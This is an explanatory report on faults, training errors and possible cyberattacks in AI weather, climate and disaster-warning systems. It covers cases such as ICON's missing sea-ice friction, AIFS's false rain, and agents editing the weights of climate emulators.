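# Software Errors and Cyberattacks in AI Systems for Climate Research and Disaster Warning

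## How AI is used in forecasting and warning, and what counts as a vulnerability

Artificial intelligence (AI) became part of routine weather forecasting in 2025 and 2026. Weather services now run AI models alongside physics-based ones. The AI models learn from past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere, while the physics-based models compute it from equations of motion, heat and moisture. Climate researchers use related programs to imitate slow and expensive simulations, other groups use AI to estimate greenhouse gas emissions, and disaster agencies have begun to use it to prepare and target warnings. All of these systems are software that depends on outside data, and they can fail because of programming mistakes, wrong data or deliberate interference.

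A public warning is produced in five stages: observation, data assimilation (combining new observations with a recent short forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere), forecasting, human interpretation, and delivery. AI and conventional models can differ at the forecasting stage, as they did for Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models at first predicted a path further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

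### Observation and data assimilation

For a storm like Isaias, forecasters rely on measurements from satellites and aircraft. A global forecast also draws on land stations, sea buoys, balloons and ships. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), a computer-security paper, reports that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that enter assimilation. Satellites in polar orbit scan the whole Earth about every 12 hours, and geostationary satellites watch one large area almost continuously. The paper counts 49 contributing satellites under US agencies, 14 under European agencies and 3 under Chinese agencies.

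Every weather service owns only part of what it uses. Germany's service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, is one of 15 global hubs through which national services exchange data, and its headquarters receives about eight terabytes of observations each day, according to its *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026). AI has only a modest role in handling observations so far. The Met Office, the British weather service, lists quality control (automatic checks that reject or down-weight implausible observations), error detection and gap filling as tasks where AI has potential, which is short of daily use.

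Observations rarely fall on the points of the regular grid that a forecast model needs, and they disagree with one another. Data assimilation turns them into one gridded estimate of present conditions, the assimilated state. The computer starts from a short forecast made a few hours earlier and adjusts it to balance two errors: the distance between the estimate and the new observations, and the distance between the estimate and the short forecast. For a single temperature at a single point, the calculation reduces to a weighted average:

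estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = F / (F + O)

F is the expected error variance of the short forecast, and O is that of the observation. Suppose the forecast gives 18 °C with variance 1 and a thermometer reads 21 °C with variance 2. Then K is one third, and the estimate is 19 °C. An operational system solves the same kind of problem for millions of values at once, so a pressure reading in one place also changes the estimated wind nearby.

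Every instrument is a little wrong, so the method has to tolerate disagreements of ordinary size. A reading that is off by no more than the usual error does not stand out the way an absurd one would, and it moves the estimate slightly. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues exploits this tolerance.

Most AI weather models still leave assimilation to a physics-based system. The main European example is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre. According to ECMWF's notes for users, the ensemble version of AIFS starts from the initial state produced by the centre's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and its developers used no raw observations in training it. Google's newest model departs from this arrangement. It takes in live geostationary satellite images every hour alongside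 a conventional analysis, and Google trained it partly on readings from individual weather stations, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Google made the change for speed, because data from physics-based systems arrive with a lag of about six hours. The change has a security drawback, because satellite images that go straight into a model skip the comparison with a short forecast that assimilation provides. Any check on them has to happen somewhere else, and Google's announcement does not describe one.

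### How an AI model makes a forecast

Developers train most AI weather models on a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather. A weather centre makes one by running a single modern assimilation system over decades of old observations and storing the resulting grids. Developers usually use ERA5, which ECMWF produces.

*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, how ECMWF trained AIFS Single, the version that gives one forecast at a time. The model receives two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and outputs the state six hours later. Training compares that output with the reanalysis and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the squared error. ECMWF repeated this 260,000 times on data from 1979 to 2022. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.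 Because an error in one step carries into the next, ECMWF trained the model further on chains of up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, using recent states from ECMWF's operational system. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

Models trained to minimize squared error produce blurred forecasts at long range. A model that predicts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the storm that did not come and once for the storm it missed, so it can lower its error by predicting an average of the possible storms. These models are also poor at showing how uncertain a forecast is. Weather services therefore want ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts that show the range of likely outcomes. With a physics-based model, they create an ensemble by running the model many times from slightly altered starting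 states and adding random disturbances to its calculations. An AI ensemble needs its own source of variation, and two designs have dominated.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*). For each 12-hour step, a neural network starts with random noise and uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to refine it, over several passes, into a plausible change in the weather. The program then adds this change to the latest state. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Starting again with different noise produces another member of the ensemble, equally plausible and just as sharp. The developers trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, although that ensemble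 has since moved to a finer grid.

ECMWF tried a diffusion model as well, then took another route for its operational ensemble. In the design that Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) set out in *AIFS-CRPS*, the program feeds random noise into the internal layers of the network once per six-hour step and does no repeated cleaning. The variety comes from the way the centre trains the model. It produces a small group of forecasts, two or four, from the same start with different noise, and scores the group as a whole with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

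score = (average distance of the members from the truth) − ½ × (average distance between members)

The second average runs over all ordered pairs, including each member with itself, and a lower score is better. If the true temperature is 20 °C, two members that both predict 22 °C score 2. Members at 18 °C and 22 °C are equally far from the truth but score 1, because their disagreement reflects uncertainty. Training on such a score rewards a spread that matches the forecast's actual uncertainty. (ECMWF used a variant that corrects for the small number of members, and later replaced it with a score that works at several spatial scales.) Lang and colleagues found that the resulting ensemble beat the physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times out to about two weeks.

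GenCast turns random noise into each new state over many passes, while AIFS adds randomness to a single pass and relies on the training score to make the resulting variation realistic. Google's newer models use a different design, called a Functional Generative Network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compared this design with GenCast. Much of the security research still concerns GenCast, so its results may not apply to the models that services run today.

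Climate emulators apply similar methods over much longer periods. An emulator is a learned model that imitates a climate model with a fraction of the computation. Some advance the atmosphere step by step, as a weather model does, and others go directly from an emissions scenario to a pattern of warming. Machine learning can also replace only part of a climate model. Lang and colleagues point to a hybrid of equations and machine learning that produces consistent simulations over many years, and the Met Office hopes to use AI for small-scale processes and local projections. Mistakes are harder to catch in climate projections than in weather forecasts, because forecasts can be checked within days, while a projection for 2080 can't be checked against observations until then.

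### Which services use AI models now

ECMWF put AIFS Single into operation on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, in July of that year. On 12 May 2026 it moved both to version 2, adding forecasts of waves and snow cover, and upgraded the physics-based IFS on the same day, according to ECMWF (2026). The old AI ensemble performed worse when it started from states that the new IFS had produced, so ECMWF retrained the AI model on trial data from the new IFS and switched the two systems together. Without this coordination, upgrading the IFS would have made the AI ensemble's forecasts worse, even though neither program contained a mistake. This kind of dependence also matters for deliberate interference.

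The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with three systems: a single AI forecast (AIGFS), an AI ensemble (AIGEFS) and a hybrid ensemble that combines AI and physics-based members. In initial tests the hybrid consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). AI forecasting is attractive partly because it needs less computing. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing its physics-based counterpart needs, according to NOAA (2025), which also reported that the first version predicted tropical cyclones' tracks better but their strength somewhat worse. An upgrade on 27 July 2026 improved the intensity forecasts, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026).

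In Germany, Deutscher Wetterdienst began running its AI model, AICON, on 2 March 2026. It trained AICON on its own data, 15 years of global weather analysed on a 13-kilometre grid, and keeps its physics-based model, ICON, central to its system. In Britain, the Met Office is still developing its AI model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* reports that FastNet now matches the service's physics-based global model on measures such as average error.

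All of these services still run their physics-based models, and this type of model still receives major investment for forecasting thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods. On 3 November 2026 NOAA introduced a new numerical system that covers all of North America with a 3-kilometre grid and hourly updates. AI models have taken over much of the forecasting several days ahead, but much less of the forecasting for the next few hours, which many local warnings depend on.

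### Interpretation and delivery

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center combine the output of several proven models, both AI and physics-based, before they issue a warning. They issue an update every six hours while a storm is active. A single model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, and the centre's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that continuity is one of the things human forecasters add. Blending was useful during Isaias, when Google DeepMind's model best predicted the storm's path but the centre's blended forecast was more accurate on its strength.

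In the 2025 season, both Google's model and AIFS had smaller track errors than the centre's official forecast, but AIFS showed "basically" no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who also relied on AIFS for intensity would have been misled. The gap between track and intensity skill has since narrowed for the best model. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts of cyclone track, intensity and wind structure are now as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

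Blending protects against errors specific to one model. It gives less protection against errors that the models share, and models that start from the same assimilated state share any errors in that state. Forecasters also cannot easily look inside an AI model to find such errors. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist whom Meszaros interviewed, said of such models that "we don't know why they might get a forecast right", or wrong. The forecaster is the last person who can stop a false forecast from becoming a false warning, but now has less explanation of how the forecast was produced.

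Delivery uses less AI than any other stage, though this is changing. Warnings reach people through alert channels such as phone messages, sirens and broadcasts. ITU's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a project in Liberia that combined an AI-generated population map, on a 100-metre grid, with data on mobile phone masts and flood-prone land. The combined data showed where people at risk live beyond the reach of phone alerts. China's MAZU system writes reports on disaster conditions and sends alerts and evacuation guidance through a phone app based on the user's location. In this system, AI affects what a warning says and who receives it, and an error could pass through fewer people before reaching the public. UNDRR's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*, the UN disaster-risk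 office's summary of the ITU report, calls for human oversight of decisions on which lives depend.

### Faults, vulnerabilities and attacks

In engineering, a fault is a mistake in code, data or training settings that can make a system give wrong results. A failure is a wrong result, or no result when one is due. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if the conditions that would trigger it never arise. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could deliberately use to make a system fail, and an attack is an attempt to do so.

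How serious a weakness is depends on who might exploit it, so security researchers define a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Imgrund and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants GenCast to predict a disaster that is not coming, or to miss one that is. This attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, and can alter a small share of the values in the assimilated state. The alterations must stay within the normal error of the measurements and average out to zero. Each of these conditions can be disputed. For example, a reader could accept the experiment's results but doubt that the attack is a serious threat, because they doubt that anyone could place chosen values in the assimilated state.

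Security has three traditional aims. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or programs without permission, so a forged satellite reading violates it. Availability means that a service works when people need it. A denial-of-service attack violates availability by flooding a warning website with traffic so that users cannot reach it, and this may happen during an emergency. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret.

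Weather services publish much of what a company would keep confidential. ECMWF, for example, releases the components of AIFS so that anyone can run it. This openness lets outside scientists find faults, but it also makes it realistic to assume that an attacker has white-box access. Weather services still need to keep some things secret, such as the passwords to an alert channel, because someone who steals them can send a false warning without tampering with a forecast.

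The definitions are easy to apply to an intruder but harder to apply to a training mistake that nobody exploits. Moldovan and colleagues report that in August 2025 ECMWF replaced the first operational version of AIFS Single to correct an error in its rainfall forecasts. An error of this sort is a fault, and each wrong rainfall figure is a failure. The fault is also a vulnerability only if someone could exploit it, regardless of whether anyone has or how much harm it does. If an outsider could feed in data that triggered the error at a chosen place and time, the fault would be a vulnerability from the day the model went live. If the error appears everywhere regardless of what anyone does, an attacker cannot control it. A trader who knows that the forecasts run too wet might still profit, but he would be exploiting users' trust in the forecasts without changing the system.

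Suppose somebody warms the sensor of an official weather station, the kind of interference suspected in a case in Paris. The software has no errors, and the instrument correctly reports the temperature of the air around it. This is still an attack on integrity, because a person has deliberately made the record false. The system is vulnerable because the sensor is within reach and someone accepts its reading without comparing it with those from neighbouring stations. "Cyberattack" is a loose description, but this report includes such interference because a false number does the same damage downstream whether it came from a hacked server or a cigarette lighter. The amount of damage depends on how the reading is used. One station has little effect on a global assimilation, which also uses data from its surroundings, but a single false reading can decide the outcome of a bet or set a false record.

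Radio interference with satellites is the hardest case to classify. Some weather satellites measure the faint microwaves that water vapour and oxygen emit naturally. A ground transmitter at a nearby frequency can drown these out or, worse, add just enough signal to look like moist air. If the transmitter's operator does not know this is happening, it is not an attack. The sensor's exposure is still a vulnerability, because a hostile operator could cause the same interference deliberately. The satellite's data may look identical in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as who ran the transmitter, what licence they held and whether they kept transmitting after someone told them about the interference.

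## Programming errors in climate models and training errors in AI models

Many failures of weather and climate software involve no attacker. Some come from programming errors, where the code does not do what the programmer intended. Others come from training errors, where the code works as intended but the developers have given the model misleading data or an unsuitable objective. A programmer can correct a programming error as soon as somebody finds it. A badly trained model may have no faulty code to correct, so its developers have to change the training and produce a new model.

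### A wrong switch in a sea-ice model

One of the best-documented coding mistakes is in ICON, the physics-based model that Deutscher Wetterdienst uses for forecasts and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg develops for climate research. *A case for open communication of bugs in climate models* (Proske, Brüggemann and colleagues, 2024) traces the mistake through the code's version history.

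Where ice covers the sea, the wind cannot push the water directly, and the water loses speed by rubbing against the ice. ICON combines the two effects in each grid cell:

stress on the ocean surface = (open-water share × wind stress) + (ice share × ice–ocean friction)

The friction depends on a drag coefficient. The program mistakenly set this coefficient to zero when computing the ocean's motion, but used the correct value for the ice's motion. In a cell with 95% ice cover, the water therefore received 5% of the wind stress and was not slowed by the ice, but still dragged the ice along.

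In March 2015, a developer added an option to turn off the friction on the ocean, presumably for testing, and left it inactive by default. A later change added two automatic checks to keep the model's settings consistent. The second check should have made sure that the no-friction option was off whenever a user turned on moving sea ice. Instead, it logged a message that the option was off, and the next line of code turned it on, overriding whatever the user had chosen. The structure of the code suggests that the programmer copied the first check and did not fully adapt the copy.

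The mistake remained in the model for almost ten years because the model kept running and its results on coarse grids looked reasonable. A coarse ocean grid cannot represent eddies, the swirling currents that put the most strain on the ice. When the developers moved to an ocean grid of about 5 kilometres, the eddies appeared, and without friction they were far too strong. In a 30-year simulation that began in 2020, a hole opened in the Arctic ice in the simulated August of 2025. By the following June, open water covered half of the Arctic basin, and by the end of August all the ice was gone. The hole spread partly because open water warmed the air, strengthened the winds and absorbed sunlight that ice would have reflected. The ice grew back the next winter, and the hole did not return in that run.

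The team had already tried and failed to remove such holes by adjusting the model's parameters. At the project's week-long hackathon in March 2024, Oliver Gutjahr, one of the scientists, volunteered to work on the problem, and others joined him. The group noticed that holes formed only where there were eddies. Maps of the eddies and the drifting ice also matched perfectly, although wind should drive the ice and the ocean should slow it. A second model, FESOM, produced a different pattern of eddies. After two days, the group used these clues to narrow the search to the part of the code where ocean and ice exchange forces, and soon found the wrong line there.

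The error was easy to correct. In a related simulation, holes had appeared three times in the first seven years. One more appeared in the year after the correction, and then none for over two decades. But the Antarctic sea ice became too thin, because the developers had chosen other settings, such as the reflectivity of the ice, to give realistic results with currents that were too strong. Tuning can hide an error, and correcting the error may at first make a model match observations less well.

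Every earlier simulation with ICON's ocean component contains the mistake. Proske and colleagues think it had little effect on coarse simulations. They identified two studies that used the high-resolution version and focused on high latitudes. They expect the conclusions of both to hold, but did not rerun the simulations to check.

Proske then asked how developers decide which bugs deserve this much effort. She and her co-author Melsen interviewed 11 scientists and programmers who work on ICON, and Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, summarized the results in *When is a climate model "good enough"?* (2025). Developers test new code before they add it to the model, but usually not afterwards. They then assume that the code is correct until the model behaves strangely or someone notices a mistake while reading the code for another reason. Even a crash is not always evidence of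 a bug, because researchers trade stability for speed and sometimes push the model beyond what it can handle. When developers suspect a bug, they may leave it in place if they estimate that its effect is too small to justify the work of fixing it.

This is a defensible way to use limited time, but the estimate holds only while people keep using the model in the same way. ICON's missing friction was nearly harmless on a coarse grid, but it became serious when people changed the grid without changing the code.

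### What defect counts can show

It is hard to say how many similar mistakes remain in climate models, and the two usual ways of estimating the number give very different impressions. One is to count defects directly. In *Assessing Climate Model Software Quality*, Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012) did this for three leading climate models, using bug reports and programmers' comments on code changes, and compared the counts with the amount of code. All three models had very low defect densities compared with well-known open-source projects of similar size. Pipitone and Easterbrook attributed this to the modellers' knowledge of the science, their caution and a rigorous development process, but also to a lack of interest in technical standards as long as the results come out right.

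The number of errors in a climate model can also be estimated from the size of its code. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) cites an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines and an average length of 500,000 lines for a global climate model, which gives between 500 and 12,500 errors per model. It also repeats a calculation by the researcher David Soergel for a program of 20,000 lines. He assumes that the program has 10 errors per 1,000 lines, that a run uses half of the code, and that one error in ten changes the results noticeably without the user realizing. Under these assumptions, the program contains 200 errors, a run executes 100 of them, and about 10 distort the results, so a correct result is almost impossible.

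Both methods count only the mistakes that somebody has noticed, so a low figure can mean careful programming or poor detection. ICON's friction error went unnoticed for nearly a decade, so no such count included it in that time. The blog post *low defect density implies climate code less not more reliable* (2012) asked how anybody knows what a climate model is supposed to produce. It noted that the only system in the comparison with a similarly low density was an air traffic control program, built with expensive mathematical methods designed to prevent errors. Climate centres do not use such methods, so the post argued that they probably overlook more errors. Easterbrook also doubted the result, and wrote on his own blog that it "may well be meaningless".

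Soergel's calculation depends on the guess that one error in ten matters. If the figure were one in 10,000, the same program would usually give the right answer. The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the output, whereas climate scientists spend much of their time comparing it with observations and other models, which is how the ICON group found its clues. Pipitone and Easterbrook argued that defects in climate models are either obvious or irrelevant. The ICON defect fits this description, except that it went from irrelevant to obvious. The low counts are therefore reasonable evidence that few large errors affect the most widely used configurations. They are much weaker evidence about a new grid, a new region or a climate far from the present one.

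A third measure is how well the code is written, regardless of the model's results. García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026), in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, examined the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. They tried to get the source code of all 262 models from the project's first six phases and obtained it for 59. They found no code from the first two phases because nobody had preserved it. They then used a program that scores Fortran code against good practice without executing it. Scores ranged from about 2.8 to 4.6 out of 10.

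The average rose slightly, from about 3.6 in the fifth phase to just under 3.9 in the sixth, but the improvement was inconsistent. The French IPSL model gained the most, from 3.97 to 4.64, while the model from NASA's Goddard Institute stayed close to 2.77. A low score means the code is harder to read and to change safely, which makes future mistakes more likely. It does not mean the results are wrong, and García-Rodríguez and colleagues found no evidence that they are. A high score would not have protected ICON either, because the faulty line was good Fortran with the wrong value in it. The access figures may matter more, since outsiders can't find mistakes in code they can't read.

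### Rain from a clear sky

The best-known training fault in an operational AI weather model affected AIFS Single, the single-forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), soon after it went into service in February 2025. At certain grid points, the model predicted rain day after day under high pressure and clear skies. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists one such point in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain usually came to 1 or 2 mm a day but sometimes reached about 25 mm, a very wet day in either place. It appeared as isolated spots on maps of accumulated rainfall.

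The false rain seemed to stay at the same locations, but its timing varied. At a problem point, some forecasts had no false rain, while others had it at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or throughout. When real rain arrived, the model seemed to add the false amount to it, which made the error much harder to detect.

ECMWF traced the problem to soil moisture. In training, developers give each variable a weight that determines how much its errors count. They had given soil moisture too much weight, and the model had learned a connection between soil moisture and rain that does not exist in nature.

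A simplified example shows how a weight can do this. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, c, and uses it both for the water gained by the soil and for the rain that falls. In most places this works well, because rain is what makes soil wetter. At one grid point, however, the training data show the soil gaining 2 mm of water with no rain, perhaps through a quirk in the reanalysis. With a weight w on soil moisture and a weight of 1 on rain, the training error is:

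error = w × (c − 2)² + (c − 0)²

The error is smallest when c = 2w / (w + 1). If w is 1, then c is 1, and the model predicts 1 mm of rain from a clear sky because this is the compromise between the two variables that gives the smallest error. If the developers cut w to 0.01, c falls to about 0.02 mm and the false rain practically disappears, but the model now misses nearly all of the soil's 2 mm gain.

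AIFS has far more adjustable numbers and doesn't have to use the same one for soil and rain. But as Moldovan and colleagues explain, it derives all its output variables from one shared internal description of the atmosphere and land, so training it to predict one variable better can change its predictions of another. They also give reasons to distrust the soil data. Soil moisture in ERA5 has known weaknesses, and its values are distributed differently in the operational data that ECMWF used for the last stage of training.

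As in the example, the fix was to reduce the weight and retrain the model. ECMWF cut the weight on soil moisture by a factor of 100 and changed as little else as possible, and the spots disappeared. ECMWF describes the new model's skill as equivalent but not identical to the old one's, which is typical when a model is repaired by retraining. Correcting one line of ICON left the rest of the code unchanged, but retraining can change every parameter in an AI model, so ECMWF had to re-evaluate all of the model's forecasts.

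According to a notice to users from ECMWF (2025), the corrected version, 1.1, replaced the old one on 31 July 2025, starting with the 06 UTC forecast. Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August 2025 as the release date, and neither source explains the difference. The notice is the better guide to the forecasts because it identifies the first run that used the new version. The later date may refer to another step, such as the publication of the model files. Anyone who uses archived AIFS rainfall forecasts from 25 February to the early hours of 31 July 2025 should therefore treat them with caution.

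The AIFS fault thus lasted about five months in operation, compared with almost ten years for the one in ICON. Errors in AIFS were easier to notice because thousands of people could compare its daily forecasts with the weather outside. Rain in the wrong place is also easier to recognize as an error than a slightly excessive ocean current under the ice.

ECMWF's list includes several problems that remained after this correction. AIFS Single underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones. It predicts clear and fully overcast skies too rarely and partial cloud too often. It sometimes predicts rain without cloud because nothing in its design keeps the two consistent. Its forecasts of sunlight around the Horn of Africa have persistent errors that the centre was still investigating. ECMWF's companion page, *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, reports that the ensemble version can develop unphysical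 patterns beneath high ground such as the Andes, particularly after day ten, and that its members differ more than they should for several variables.

Some of these errors, such as the excess of partial cloud, come from the blurring that training on squared error is known to cause. But nobody had intended or predicted the false rain. Users need to know about both kinds of error, and a public list serves them better than a correction mentioned only in the release notes.

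### Keeping outputs within physical limits

AI models can also produce values that are impossible in nature. A pre-operational version of AIFS often predicted slightly negative rainfall and, in places, more convective rain (the kind that falls from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain. The equations in a physics-based model rule out many such results, but an AI model can only learn to avoid them during training.

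The developers' answer was a bounding layer, a final step in the network that forces each output into its permitted range. For total rainfall the step is simply:

rain = max(0, x)

where x is the network's raw output. Cloud cover has to lie between 0 and 1, so the layer replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. For convective rain the network predicts a fraction between 0 and 1, which the layer multiplies by the total, and the part can then never exceed the whole.

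Several AI models replace negative values with zero after the model finishes. This is easier than applying the limit during training, but Moldovan and colleagues show why it helps to have the limit in place then. Suppose that, without it, the model predicts −0.2 mm at a dry point. Training pushes the prediction up towards zero. If the model predicts 0.25 mm where 0.45 mm of drizzle fell, training pushes that prediction up by the same amount, because both are 0.2 mm too low. The model therefore receives the same signal for a dry place as for a place that was wetter than predicted. Over many repetitions, predictions for dry places drift to slightly positive values, and the forecast fills with drizzle that never falls. The bounding layer changes −0.2 to 0 before the program calculates the error, so the error at the dry point is zero and training doesn't push the prediction up.

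To test this explanation, the developers retrained the model without the bounding layer for rainfall and kept everything else the same. In a five-day forecast, the version without the layer left about 10% of grid points dry and put light rain on about 60%. With the layer, about 30% were dry and about 40% had light rain. Over the summer of 2023, the version without the layer forecast rain no better than the older model, so most of the improvement in rainfall forecasts, which was up to 12%, came from the layer.

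Bounding does not make the model conserve mass or energy, and it can't catch a wrong value that is physically possible. It would not have caught the 25 mm of false rain in the Fens, since that much rain can fall there. ECMWF still lists traces of rain in deserts as a known issue for both versions of AIFS.

### Why these systems are hard to test

Programmers normally test software by comparing its output with a known correct answer. Climate modellers have no such answer for the future, and even when they compare a model with past observations, they have to allow for its approximations, such as simplified clouds. If they accept a half-degree difference because of the clouds, they can miss a coding mistake that shifts the result by a quarter of a degree.

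Climate modelers can at least check that a change to the program has not altered results it should not affect. The strictest check requires bit-for-bit agreement, meaning the new program must reproduce every digit of the old output. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling*, explain why this is often impossible. Computers round numbers at each step, so the order of operations matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new compiler or a different processor may add the same numbers in a different order. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a difference in the sixteenth digit grows until, after some weeks of simulated time, the two runs have completely different weather, even though both may be correct.

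Ensemble consistency testing statistically compares a new version of a climate model with an accepted one. Testers run the accepted version many times from very slightly different starting states to measure how much its results vary by chance. They then run the new version a few times and check whether its results fall within that spread. Suppose that 100 accepted runs give an average global temperature of 14.00 °C with a standard deviation of 0.02 °C. A new run at 14.01 °C would fall well within the spread, but one at 14.10 °C would be five standard deviations from the average, which points to a real change in the model. Actual tests compare many variables together.

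The method suits a move to a new computer or compiler, when the simulated climate should not change. It is of little help when developers add a new physical process, because the results should then differ. It also uses the accepted version as its standard, so it cannot detect a mistake that both versions share. ICON would have passed the test during the ten years when friction was missing, and the corrected version could have failed.

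Altuntas and colleagues recommend adding formal verification, in which a tool proves mathematically that a piece of code has a stated property. They used one such tool to check a bug fix in an ocean mixing scheme. In principle, formal verification could also prove that the ice in a model slows the ocean as much as the ocean pushes the ice. But existing tools require specialist knowledge and lack ready-made ways to describe climate models, so formal verification has so far covered only small pieces of these models.

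Researchers can verify less of an AI model, because its code reveals little about what it has learned. A climate emulator stores its behaviour in a million to a billion weights, or parameters, none of which has a label such as "friction" or "soil". Researchers can examine the weights only by changing some and observing the effects, which takes many experiments.

### AI agents that edit climate emulators

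Language-model agents, AI systems that write and run code to carry out a task, can already build simple climate models. In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), agents used 35 years of observations to produce models of El Niño that rival a published one. Agents also make mistakes, and *CMIP-Forge* (2026), which describes a system in which an agent analyses climate data, reports that written instructions alone did not prevent them. The system therefore has automatic safeguards, including a program that inspects every block of code before it runs and another that prints the minimum, mean and maximum of each result so that absurd values stand out.

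In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for repairs that need no retraining. The researchers set the questions and proposed most of the hypotheses. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the simulations and supervised the other agents, which were based on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These agents reviewed results and made independent predictions. Before each confirmatory test, one agent fixed the predictions and a second checked the procedure. A third scored the results.

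The agents first multiplied groups of weights by 0.9 and recorded how the next forecast step changed. They also made random changes of the same size for comparison. The scaling typically had a larger effect than the random change in 9 of 20 model components, about the same effect in 6, and a smaller effect in 5. They then used longer simulations to test specific edits, three of which reduced a known error.

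| Emulator | Error before the edit | What the agents changed | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (1.4° version) | Simulations broke down after about four months | Halved six columns of weights that control high-altitude winds, and used the developers' own pressure correction | Seven runs continued for 5 to 11 years | Runs with one random seed became far too cold high above the North Pole |
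| DLESyM v1.0 | Arctic air 5.8 to 7.1 °C too warm | Recalculated part of the ocean network | Arctic error fell to between 0.5 and 2.0 °C | Every edited run failed 9 to 26 of 80 climate checks |
| Pangu-Weather | Near-surface air 2.1 °C too cold after 60 days | Adjusted 6,144 output weights | Error fell to 0.8 °C | In ten-day tests, adding a fixed amount of warming to each forecast worked as well or better |

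The NeuralGCM result is the strongest of the three. None of three random changes to the same six columns prevented the instability. In a separate 20-year test, all six edited runs stayed within plausible limits, while all six unedited runs left them within four years. The Pangu-Weather edit is less convincing as a repair. If adding a constant to the temperature has the same effect, the edit has probably compensated for the cooling without removing its cause, much as tuning had compensated for ICON's currents. The agents also tried to improve ten-day forecasts from seven weather models, including both current versions of AIFS, but no edit met the standard the team had set beforehand.

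The audits caught several kinds of errors. Before a set of year-long simulations, the team recorded 41 predictions about what certain edits would do, and the scoring program rejected 29 of them. Under less strict rules, the team could easily have presented some of these as partial successes. One benchmark used the wrong array size, 180 instead of 181, so the team corrected the check and reran the benchmark. Two reviewers who recounted the raw output found that a pair of NeuralGCM runs with the same random seed had diverged within a month. The team had to treat them as separate simulations, for the same reason that bit-for-bit tests often fail.

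Another check showed that a problem in an older emulator, DLWP, lay partly outside its weights. The emulator needs the time of day to account for the sun's position. With the clock fixed at the start of the forecast, the simulated world was 1.2 °C too warm, but with the clock advancing correctly, it was 8 °C too cold. As in ICON, one mistake had been hiding a larger error elsewhere. An agent that judged edits only by average temperature would have left the clock error in place.

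## False and missed warnings without an attacker

A warning is false if the dangerous event it predicts does not happen, and missed if the event happens but people receive no warning, or one that is too late or too mild to act on. A forecast can be wrong without leading to either. For example, the false rain in the early AIFS forecasts was usually too light to warrant a public warning.

Most automatic warning systems estimate a quantity, such as wind speed or the strength of shaking, and send a warning when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms. Engineers measure the result with recall, the share of events that the system warned about, and precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. When events are rare, a system can have excellent recall even if most of its warnings are false.

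### Why rare events make false warnings common

Suppose that a system catches 99% of events, raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days, and faces one event in ten years. Ten years contain about 3,652 days. On average the system gives 0.99 real warnings in that time and about 3.65 false ones, so:

precision = 0.99 / (0.99 + 3.65) ≈ 0.21

Only about one warning in five is real. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

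| Assumption changed | Real warnings in ten years | False warnings in ten years | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 3.65 | 21% |
| The system catches every event | 1.00 | 3.65 | 22% |
| False alarms on 0.01% of days | 0.99 | 0.37 | 73% |
| One event every year | 9.90 | 3.64 | 73% |

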